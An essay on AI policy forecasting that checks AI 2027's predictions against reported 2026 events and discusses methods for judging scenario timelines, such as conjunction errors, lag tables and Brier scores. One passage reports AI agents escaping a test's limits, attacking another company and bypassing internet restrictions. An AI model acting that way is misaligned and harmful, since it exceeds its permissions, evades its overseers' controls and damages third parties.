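In the story, the President tightens OpenBrain's contract in February 2027 and the company complies. A forecaster could have counted this prediction as correct if a leading company accepted new terms letting the government set its security or staffing rules. A year before the story's date, the Pentagon pressed a leading company to accept new terms, but these covered how the Pentagon could use the company's AI, and the company refused them.

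The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic wanted exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that current models were too unreliable for such weapons and that such surveillance would violate Americans' rights. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to agree, according to the Brookings podcast *Does the Anthropic Pentagon feud mean the end of responsible AI*.

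Anthropic said the Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to remove the limits, and also to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. The threats conflict, because using the Act implies that the government needs Claude, while the label implies that Claude is too dangerous to buy.

The government carried out the second threat. On 27 February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the same day that no military contractor could do business with the company. He made the formal determination on 3 March, one week after the ultimatum.

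The government had less power over Anthropic than the White House has over OpenBrain. A contract gives officials influence only as long as the company values it more than what they ask for in return. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, while Anthropic's annualised revenue was $14 billion in February and more than $47 billion by May. Some defence contractors stopped using Claude, but it gained popularity with the public and became the top free app in Apple's American store on 28 February.

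Courts then became involved, which never happens in *AI 2027*. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. On 26 March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked one designation and the President's order to the agencies. In August she made the ruling against that designation permanent and called the Pentagon's action "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

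An appeals court in Washington, however, upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic under the second law on 25 September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that under this law Hegseth's decision only had to be reasonable, and that the judges resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The court accepted that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation, and held that this could justify an exclusion even if Anthropic meant no harm. One of the three judges dissented.

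Anthropic had challenged the ruling by mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Seventeen former national security officials had asked the court to reconsider. They pointed out that Hegseth announced his decision four days before making the formal determination, and argued that he found his reasons afterwards.

*AI 2027* left out the courts because its team considered them too slow or too deferential to matter. The first court blocked a presidential order within 27 days, which would be fast enough to affect even the story's October crisis. The appeals court's reasoning offers more support for the claim about deference. A forecaster should therefore expect a company to sue when the government coerces it, but be much less sure that the company will win, especially where officials can choose between two laws.

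### Officials delay a model's release

Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 and kept it from the public because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. This resembles OpenBrain's decision to keep Agent-2 in-house, except that Anthropic announced what the model could do and let outsiders use it for defence.

On 2 June the President signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary system in which government and industry would evaluate frontier models. A week later Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, in collaboration with the government, and Fable 5, a version with added safeguards, to the public.

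On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using either model. Anthropic switched both off for every customer, probably because it could not check so many people's nationality at short notice. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and the models returned.

The department restricted the model three days after its release. A forecaster who had expected lawyers to spend months deciding whether access to a model over the internet counts as an export would have been badly wrong. The government also reacted more strongly than it does in the story, where officials let OpenBrain sell a model they consider extremely dangerous. But the order lasted only 18 days, and it may have delayed the model without making it any safer.

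In September the US government intervened again. Young Journalists Club's *تحولات سال ۲۰۲۷ میتواند مسیر آینده این فناوری را تعیین کند*, a Persian summary of forecasts from *The Economist*, reports that the United States withheld a new Anthropic model from Britain's AI Security Institute for 17 days. etnet's *2027年AI從「人類的輔助工具」蛻變為「自主決策的實體」*, a Chinese summary of the *State of AI Report 2026*, adds that the White House required leading companies to pass an American security review before giving the institute new models. Both accounts are second-hand. If they are right, the team correctly expected Britain to lose access but was wrong about the cause. The cause matters because Britain would have to negotiate with the US government rather than close a loophole in its agreement with a company.

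### The White House accord

A fair test of the October 2027 Oversight Committee prediction, written in advance, would require a body that includes federal officials and can stop a company from using a model internally. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, meets neither condition.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the main commitments in the one-page accord. Each company will monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and for attempts to access systems they should not enter. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an outside auditor will check the company. A committee of the company's board will then review its compliance. Trump called the approach "self-policing".

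Anthropic was among the signatories, four days after the appeals court upheld its exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. One part of the government was treating the company as a safety partner while another treated it as a security risk. In the story, the administration follows a single policy towards OpenBrain after its internal debates, so a forecaster working from the story would probably not have expected this split.

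On 3 December, officials met the companies to set dates for the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to hire an auditor and form their internal teams by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have their board committees meet by then. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making the framework binding. If it did, and gave officials a say over internal use, the accord could become something like the Oversight Committee before October 2027.

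On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The name refers to AI in general, because an executive order signed on the day of the accord required officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The force coordinates federal policy and has 120 days, until about 1 February, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. In November the Justice Department created its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

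Choosing an intelligence chief fits the story, in which national security officials come to dominate AI policy. But Clayton's force is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups, while in the story a few dozen officials make the decisions in secret.

### China and the two governments' talks

One forecast was that China would begin to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026. A forecaster could have counted it as correct only if a central government order made at least two leading companies pool their research or chips.

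Undoing Meta's purchase of Manus does not qualify, because it kept one company's technology and staff in China but did not merge AI companies. etnet presents it as part of a wider effort to control exports of AI technology. This shows that Beijing regards AI companies as strategic assets, which was one premise of the forecast. Anyone can also download most Chinese models, according to the Young Journalists Club, and a government building a guarded national project would have a reason to stop its companies from giving away their best work. The evidence is incomplete, because Beijing could order companies to share research without announcing it.

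The US and Chinese governments began talking earlier than they do in the story. On 25 September 2026, after Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. Axios reported the agreement in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

This counts against the scenario's depiction of American diplomats ignoring Chinese approaches, but not against its forecast that distrust will block a serious treaty, since neither government agreed to limit its AI. An incident channel could still speed up later negotiations, because officials would already know one another and have agreed on some terms. That would help explain how a president could reach an agreement within a year, as in *AI 2040*.

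### What the story left out

In *AI 2027*, no American state passes an AI law, although OpenBrain hopes the federal government will override such laws. California passed its transparency law, SB 53, within six months of the story's publication. New York followed with the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). A state can act while Washington is deadlocked, and a company that sells nationwide has to comply. The omission probably comes from the team's focus on the White House, and a writer could correct it by giving large states their own policy events.

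The European Union delayed its rules for high-risk AI by 16 months, in part because European governments were worried about the cost to business. The story has European leaders who are badly informed and have little influence, but no government in it relaxes its own timetable as AI improves. Scenario writers tend to assume that alarming progress produces more regulation.

The company pauses are the most important omission, because the story branches on a decision about whether to stop using a suspect AI. In the summer of 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test, and many joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It stopped much more of its work in September, after another agent got around restrictions on its internet access,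 as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

OpenAI made these decisions without a government committee and with American competitors close behind. In the story, OpenBrain is two months ahead of China, and its leaders consider a pause too dangerous. The real pauses show that competition does not always prevent a company from stopping. They are weaker evidence about OpenBrain's decision, because a company gives up much less by pausing for a few weeks than by shutting down the system that does most of its research.

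Company leaders also began to call for slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development* (2026). In the story, only the losing companies ask for restraint, and they want it applied to OpenBrain.

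These endorsements have not yet become an agreement. The Young Journalists Club reports that the Trump administration refused to consider exempting the companies from antitrust law, which bans competitors from colluding, and that no company trusts the others to stop voluntarily. The *State of AI Report*, in etnet's summary, treats the calls as moral appeals because there is no common way to verify compliance. An antitrust exemption would be a good policy event to forecast because it is easy to date and a joint slowdown could be illegal without one.

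### Why policy needs a separate clock

The Pentagon signed its contracts three months after the team published the story. In the story, those contracts expand about 19 months after publication. AI progress ran at 65% of the story's pace, but stretching the story's dates to match would make this forecast less accurate, because it would move the expansion to about 29 months after publication, in the autumn of 2027. Using the later figure of 75% would still move it to about 25 months.

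The table also doesn't show that governments generally move faster than the story. In December 2026, any real event that resembles a forecast for 2027 must have come early, because the late ones haven't happened yet. This affects seven of the nine rows. A fair comparison of dates isn't possible until the end of 2027, and it must include the predicted events that never occur.

Comparing each policy event with the capability that triggers it avoids some of this difficulty. Officials in the story plan to use the Defense Production Act when AI has made OpenBrain's research 25 times faster. When the Pentagon threatened to use it in February 2026, Anthropic's technical staff had reported a median twofold speed-up in coding in the latest survey, and the AI Futures Project thought the effect on research as a whole was much smaller. The government threatened to use the law at a far lower level of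 capability because it wanted to use an existing product without restrictions, a reason unrelated to automated research.

Other parts of policy lagged behind the technology. For *Behind the Curtain — AI 2027*, a column about the coming year rather than the AI 2027 scenario, VandeHei and Allen (2026) spoke to more than 50 leaders in government, business, AI and cybersecurity. All expected constant and highly disruptive cyberattacks over the next 18 months. The White House and Congress had concentrated on safety rules and datacentres rather than imminent cyber risks until about October, six months after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding software flaws. The columnists describe a government with too few staff and too little AI expertise to protect its own systems.

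So the same administration could restrict a model within three days but took about half a year to turn its attention to the attacks such models make possible. Restricting the model took one order from one department to one company, while defending against the attacks requires thousands of agencies, utilities and businesses to repair old software. Some of the November outages seem to have come from those repairs. A forecaster could reasonably expect executive orders, contracts and threats soon after officials want something from a company, but should allow much longer for anything many organisations must carry out.

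Congress passed none of the American measures in the table, which fits the passive role that the *AI 2027* team gave it. But the Democrats won new majorities in the November 2026 midterm elections, and Engadget expects them to investigate the technology companies' conduct over the previous two years. RMF24's *Te dwa zjawiska zdefiniują 2027 rok*, a Polish report on *The Economist*'s forecasts, says they plan to make AI regulation a priority. They take over in January 2027, nine months before Congress issues its subpoenas in *AI 2027*. The election calendar set the January date, so it didn't depend on how fast AI advanced or how much alarm it caused.

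## How to judge whether a scenario timeline is plausible

Most of the policy events in *AI 2027* are set in 2027, so a reader in December 2026 can check only a few of them against what happened. Simple arithmetic and a few questions about each step can help the reader judge the rest in advance.

### Multiplying the steps

The story has eight main steps. An American company builds an AI that does most of the company's research, keeps it in-house, loses a copy to Chinese spies and accepts new security rules from the Pentagon. A safety memo leaks, Congress issues subpoenas, the White House creates an oversight committee, and the committee votes on whether to stop using the AI. If each step has a 70% chance (an invented figure) given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.7 to the eighth power, or 5.8%.

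The low probability of the full sequence does not refute a scenario that was meant to be roughly right. Other equally detailed scenarios are improbable too. A version with the same first seven steps but no vote has only a 2.5% chance. A scenario can also be useful when some of its steps don't happen. If each step independently has a 70% chance, there is a 55% chance that at least six of the eight happen. A critic who quotes the 5.8% chance of all eight happening should therefore say how many failed steps they would accept, and the writer should say in advance which steps matter most.

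Each added detail makes a story less likely, but often makes it feel more likely. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman studied this error, the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two events together to be more probable than one of them. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland. The average answers (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events. But the suspension must be at least as likely as both events together, because it happens whenever both do.

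The mention of Poland may have helped the second group of analysts see a route to a suspension that the first group had overlooked. That would be a reasonable excuse for the gap, but it would also mean that the first group's estimate was too low. Readers of a scenario timeline are in the second group's position. Someone who has just read about a stolen model and a leaked memo may give the oversight committee a higher probability than someone who hears only about the committee, even though the first reader is judging more events.

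Details that give a cause or motive are especially persuasive. Tversky and Kahneman's students ranked it more likely that a businessman had killed an employee when the description added that he did it to stop the man from talking to the police. In *Burdensome Details*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky recommends asking a futurist where each detail came from. For example, if the story includes an arms race with China, how does the writer know that it will be China? A separate security forecast supports *AI 2027*'s account of the theft of the model's weights, but nothing comparable supports the committee's 6–4 vote.

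Counting cases also helps. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave the second group the higher figure, which is impossible. When students were instead asked how many of 100 men fell into each group, only 25% made the mistake, and only 11% did when they also estimated how many of the 100 were over 55. A reader of *AI 2027* could likewise imagine 100 versions of 2027 and estimate in how many a memo leaks, in how many the White House creates a committee, and in how many both happen.

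### When multiplication gives too low an answer

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance of passing each stage, or about a 2% chance of passing all six. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

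Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, blames three habits for errors of this kind:

- **Failing to update.** A forecaster should judge each stage as if the earlier ones had really happened, but it is hard to imagine how much those events would change her mind.
- **Forgetting other routes.** An outcome may not need every stage on the list.
- **Choosing middling numbers.** People hesitate to say 95%, so a long enough list can make almost anything look impossible.

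All three could affect an estimate for the oversight committee. The White House is more likely to act after China has stolen a model and Congress has issued subpoenas than it is today. If the first four steps stay at 70% and the last four rise to 90%, the chance of the whole sequence is 16% instead of 5.8%. The committee could also form without a theft or leak, for example after an AI caused a serious accident.

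Others defend multiplying the probabilities of stages. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replies to Yudkowsky's criticism of Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. He argues that listing the stages forces a forecaster to think them through and guards against the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect projects to go more smoothly than they do. *Multiple stage fallacy*, another account of the Silver case, allows that Silver's low forecast in 2015 may have been reasonable. Silver more likely erred in the chances he gave the last two stages if Trump passed the first four. So the method is sound as long as the forecaster updates at each stage and adds the probability of other routes to the outcome.

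*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite error, which is to overestimate an outcome's probability by adding routes to it carelessly. Suppose a writer lists ten independent ways the government might take over an AI company and gives each a 10% chance. The chance of at least one happening is 65%, but if the true figure for each is 5%, it is 40%. Aschenbrenner's argument that many different shocks lead to a government project is open to this error, so each of his routes needs as much scrutiny as a single chain would.

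### Putting the surprises back

Likely steps can also add up to an unlikely whole when a writer leaves out surprises. Lifland gives the example of a wild event with a 3% chance each month. The chance of going 24 months without one is 0.97^24, or about 48%, so the chance of at least one is about 52%. Leaving the event out is the right guess for any single month, but it is slightly more likely than not to be wrong over the two years. As Lifland told AXRP, whether it is the likelier choice depends on the level of abstraction.

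A scenario writer can use random draws to add surprises to a timeline. She lists events that would change AI policy, such as an attack on Taiwan, a stock market crash, the death of a president or a disaster caused by AI, and estimates that together they have a 3% chance each month. For each month she then draws a number from 1 to 100 and includes one of the events if the number is 3 or lower. Over two years, about 48% of scenarios written this way will have no such event, 36% will have exactly one, and 16% will have two or more. If she writes six scenarios, about three should contain at least one.

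Lifland also saw that including such events lets critics attack the particular one the writer chose. In the summer of 2026, hundreds of AI agents escaped a test and attacked another company, which would have looked far-fetched in a story written in early 2025. A writer who publishes only one story can at least say which surprises she considered and how each would change the policy events. For example, a war over Taiwan might distract the President from AI for a year, and a disaster caused by AI might make him act within a week.

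A scenario that leaves out surprises also tends to put milestones too early, because a war or a ban can delay a milestone by much more than a lucky breakthrough can bring it forward.

### Separating the capability date from the response lag

A scenario set in 2027 gives one date for an AI capability and one for the government's response. To estimate the probability of that response, a forecaster also needs to consider other dates when the capability might arrive.

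Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether Congress will require licences for the most powerful AI models by the end of 2029. She expects Congress to act only after AI can automate most of an AI company's research. The figures in this table are invented.

| Milestone arrives at the start of | Probability of that date | Chance of a law by the end of 2029 | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
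| 2027 | 20% | 75% | 15% |
| 2028 | 25% | 60% | 15% |
| 2029 | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| A later year, or never | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| **Total** | **100%** | | **36%** |

The answer is 36%. Someone who had read only a story set in 2027 would be right about how Congress behaves but would say 75%, because they would treat a date with a 20% chance as certain.

The third column assumes a response lag in which Congress has a 30% chance of acting within one year of the milestone, 60% within two and 75% within three. A forecaster can base these figures on past shocks and keep them when her capability forecast changes. If new evidence led her to assign the first three dates probabilities of 40%, 25% and 10%, the total would rise to 48% without any change in her view of Congress.

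The lag also depends on the policy instrument. Presidents have usually acted faster than Congress, so she might put the chance of an executive order at 70% within one year, 85% within two and 90% within three. If she keeps the original capability dates, the total probability is 53%.

The forecaster should also check whether the same lag suits every date, because a new president takes office in January 2029 and might need months to appoint officials and settle on a policy. The government might also act before the milestone, as it did when the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. If Congress has a 10% chance of passing the law even when the milestone comes after 2029 or never, the total probability that the law passes rises from 36% to just under 40%.

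Adding a typical lag to the median date for a capability usually gives too early a date for the response. In the forecasts Lifland described to AXRP, his median dates for an automated coder and for AI better than top experts were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was 1.25 years. The gap between the median dates is larger because both waits could turn out to be very long. If the wait for a capability and the wait for the response each have a median of one year and a constant monthly chance of ending, the median for the total wait is about 2.4 years rather than two.

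### Checking one step of AI 2027

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the most questionable policy event is the President's use of the Defense Production Act in November 2027 to make five weaker AI companies close their AGI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Assuming the committee has already voted to slow down, the event's plausibility depends on whether the President knew enough to act, whether he had a motive and the legal power, and what his opponents would do.

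**Knowledge.** The story is convincing about what the President knows. He had the plan drawn up in August, and his officials know about Agent-4 and know that China is two months behind. He would also need to know who owns and who leases each large group of chips, but he could learn this from the companies' accounts and contracts.

**Motive.** OpenBrain's safer system is much slower at research than Agent-4, and pooling the companies' chips would make up for some of the difference. OpenBrain would want the deal too. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* describes the whole scenario as a variation on an OpenAI business plan, because the government would remove the leader's competitors and let it take their staff and hardware. OpenBrain would therefore lobby hard for the plan, which makes the plan more plausible, but the President might distrust advice from the company that gains most.

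**Legal power.** *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* suggests only that the Defense Production Act *may* allow the government to centralise AGI development. The President can use the Act to put defence orders first and allocate scarce materials and facilities. He might therefore order a datacentre's owner to do paid work for OpenBrain before other customers' work. Forcing the owner to sell its chips and give up a line of business goes much further. President Truman seized the country's steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him within two months, even though the Act was already law. Most of the Act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them, so a writer should check that they would still be in force.

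**Opponents.** In *My response to AI 2027*, the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) asks what would happen if both sides gained AI superpowers instead of only one. He is writing about how people could defend themselves against a hostile AI, but the question also applies to companies. In the story, the weaker companies accept seats on the committee and don't sue, even though by November they have very capable AI systems of their own that could draft lawsuits within hours. They could also move work abroad or publish their models' weights before losing control of them. China might see the pooled chips as preparation for a final sprint and try to sabotage them.

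The table compares the forced sale with a narrower order that gives OpenBrain priority on the other companies' machines. Each percentage is invented and applies only if the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Forced sale | Priority order |
|---|---|---|
| The President knows enough to act | 95% | 95% |
| He wants to do it | 70% | 70% |
| He has the legal power | 40% | 75% |
| Opponents fail to stop it | 50% | 70% |
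| **The step succeeds** | **13%** | **35%** |

The companies might also sell voluntarily, so the full probability that the chips change hands is probably higher than 13%. But the writer could use the comparison to improve the story by switching to the priority order. Scenario scrutiny can bring out how such a change affects later events. In this case, the weaker companies would survive and keep their researchers, and their leaders would have no reason to join OpenBrain's committee.

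### Making a scenario scorable

Most steps in a scenario timeline have no probability, so when a step doesn't happen, nobody can say how wrong the writer was. Writers can fix this by adding resolution criteria and a probability to the most important steps.

For the priority order, the question could be: "By 31 December 2027, will a federal agency cite the Defense Production Act in ordering one company to supply computing time to an AI developer?" The criteria should say that threats and voluntary agreements don't count, and specify whether an order still counts if a court later overturns it. They should also cover secret orders, perhaps by scoring the question as "no" unless the order becomes public by the end of 2028.

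The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. The workshop's 34% forecast for a government-led project would score (0.34 − 1)², or 0.44, if the event happens and (0.34 − 0)², or 0.12, if it doesn't. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

Under this rule, forecasters get the best (lowest) expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes the chance is 34% can expect an average score of 0.22 if she says 34%, 0.39 if she says 75% to attract attention, and 0.28 if she says 10% to seem cautious.

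You can learn little from one score, because a sensible 34% forecast will look bad about a third of the time. Suppose, again with invented figures, that three people forecast the same 20 policy events and seven happen.

| Forecaster | Method | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Storyteller | Treats all 20 events as certain | 0.65 |
| Cautious forecaster | Gives every event 34% | 0.23 |
| Discriminating forecaster | Gives 70% to ten events, of which six happen, and 10% to the other ten, of which one happens | 0.17 |

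*AI 2027* never claimed that each event was certain, so it would be unfair to score it like the storyteller's forecast. But without a probability for each event, a grader can't tell whether its forecast is more like the cautious forecaster's or the discriminating forecaster's.

Separate forecasts for several deadlines help when an event happens at an unexpected time. A writer might give a law a 10% chance of passing by the end of 2027, 25% by the end of 2028 and 34% by the end of 2029. If it passes in mid-2028, the three forecasts score 0.01, 0.56 and 0.44, so the writer gets credit for thinking it unlikely to pass by the end of 2027. A conditional forecast can't be scored if its condition never occurs, so the workshop's 34% will go unscored if no American developer builds the system by the end of 2035.

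To build up track records sooner, Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away. They cite an experiment that the researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on other questions) both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of mathematics problems. The AI experts improved in the second year, but the superforecasters kept underestimating. Forecasters need a separate track record on policy questions, because someone who predicts test scores well may know little about Congress. Even someone with a good record on precise, short-term questions may not forecast well on vague ones about the 2030s.

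### Forecasts that change what they predict

Scores become harder to interpret when people act on a forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that China will steal a leading model's weights next year. The model's developer reads this and improves its security, which cuts the chance to 20%, and no theft takes place. Her Brier score is 0.16, which is worse than the 0.04 she would have received for saying 20%, even though her warning lowered the risk.

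She can reduce this problem with two conditional forecasts, such as 40% if the company keeps its present security and 20% if it adopts specified protections by June. Only the forecast whose condition comes true gets a score. The two forecasts also give the company an estimate of what the protections would achieve.

A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's Law, which began as an observation about the progress of computer chips. The industry then adopted it as a shared target, and companies believed they would fall behind if they missed it. Forecasts of AI progress could likewise attract the money and talent that speed it up, while a forecast of slow progress could make officials complacent.

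Washington's policy towards China may be another case. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips partly because it was concerned about the arrival of AGI and believed the first country to build it would gain irreversible dominance. The restrictions then gave China a reason to build its own chips and treat AI as a contest. If so, expectations about AGI helped create the rivalry on which later forecasts depend. This doesn't show that any one published scenario changed a policy, because officials heard similar claims from many people and had other reasons to restrict exports.

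Readers should therefore ask who would gain if officials believed a forecast. A company that predicts a race with China may also want a defence contract. Its prediction may still be true, but the possible motive is a reason to look for support from someone who wouldn't gain from it. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so several of them may make the same mistake.

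### Planning without a precise date

In an April 2026 RAND review of AGI forecasting and scenario analysis, Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios, not as precise estimates to optimise policy around. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely, because it is plausible and would have severe consequences. Sarma and colleagues recommend choosing AI scenarios the same way and prioritising those that governments have neglected.

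The review also matches different policies to different kinds of evidence. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can do in pre-release tests. Help for workers can wait for signs of job losses, although the government has to build the benefit and training systems years earlier. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

Sarma and colleagues want officials to set clear triggers for reassessing their plans. For example, officials should revise their slower scenarios if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it automates more than half of AI research. But they warn against "trip wires" that would set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams, and many tests have become too easy for it, but no single milestone has dramatically changed policy. Thresholds are hard to choose in advance, and people dispute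 what they mean once AI has crossed them.

Officials could follow both pieces of advice if a trigger required them to meet and reconsider but let them decide how to respond. In *AI 2027*, AI does most AI research by August 2027. A rule based on the 50% threshold would have required a formal review at least two months before the memo leaked in October, and could have involved Congress.

The review is less convincing about dates. It calls the difference between AGI in 2027 and in 2030 "a distinction of limited operational consequence". That may be true for deciding whether to train more AI specialists, but the difference matters a great deal for a sequence of policy events, because a different president will be in office by 2030. The review itself concedes that many of its proposed preparations may not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right.

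### Does one detailed story inform or mislead officials?

Supporters of detailed scenarios argue that vague warnings are easy to accept and then ignore. A writer who says only that "governments will respond to AI" is almost certain to be right but gives an official nothing to check. The writer of a detailed story must decide who tells the White House and what power the White House uses, and critics must say which step they reject. Lifland told AXRP that a story also reaches more people than an abstract argument and makes the danger feel more real. He was pleased that some readers who thought *AI 2027* was wrong still found it worth reading. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that his team thought it had helped advance the debate.

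The story can be valuable to officials even if its sequence is unlikely. An official who reads that OpenBrain keeps its best model in-house might ask which agency would know if a real company did the same. Scott Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* concludes that if AI becomes very good at hacking, the government will face intense pressure to step in, probably before AI can make biological weapons. That conclusion doesn't depend on most of the plot, so officials could prepare for the pressure even if they don't expect anything like the story's Oversight Committee to form.

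Critics can reply that the qualities that make a story persuasive also make it misleading. Professional forecasters gave a higher probability to an invasion and a diplomatic break together than others gave to the break alone, and officials are probably prone to the same error. A busy official may remember from *AI 2027* that China steals the weights and ends up only two months behind the United States, but forget that the writers were unsure about both. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* also argues that politicians who don't follow AI closely, such as JD Vance, will see OpenBrain and DeepCent as OpenAI and DeepSeek. They could then believe things about the two real companies that the writers never tried to justify.

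Planning for the wrong scenario may also do harm that is hard to see, because nobody can count the research that hasty rules prevent. Sarma and colleagues note that such rules can favour large companies over start-ups and obstruct defensive uses of AI.

Publishing several scenarios makes it harder to mistake one for a prediction. *Advanced AI possible futures*, from the Centre for Future Generations, gives each of its five scenarios two endings and a section on its assumptions. But an official given ten endings may pick the one that fits the policy she already favours, or conclude that nobody knows what will happen.

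A single detailed story is a good way to find gaps in a government's plans but a poor way to estimate the odds of an event. An official can use *AI 2027* to look for gaps without believing its dates. Before using it to estimate odds, she should ask for probabilities for the main steps and read at least one story with a different premise, such as Veld's scenario in which three companies are close rivals.

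Researchers could test how serious the risk of misleading officials is by giving one group a detailed story and another a one-page list of the same events with probabilities. A week later, both groups would estimate the chance of an oversight committee and name the preparations they would make. If the story's readers gave much higher probabilities but named no better preparations, the critics would have the stronger case.
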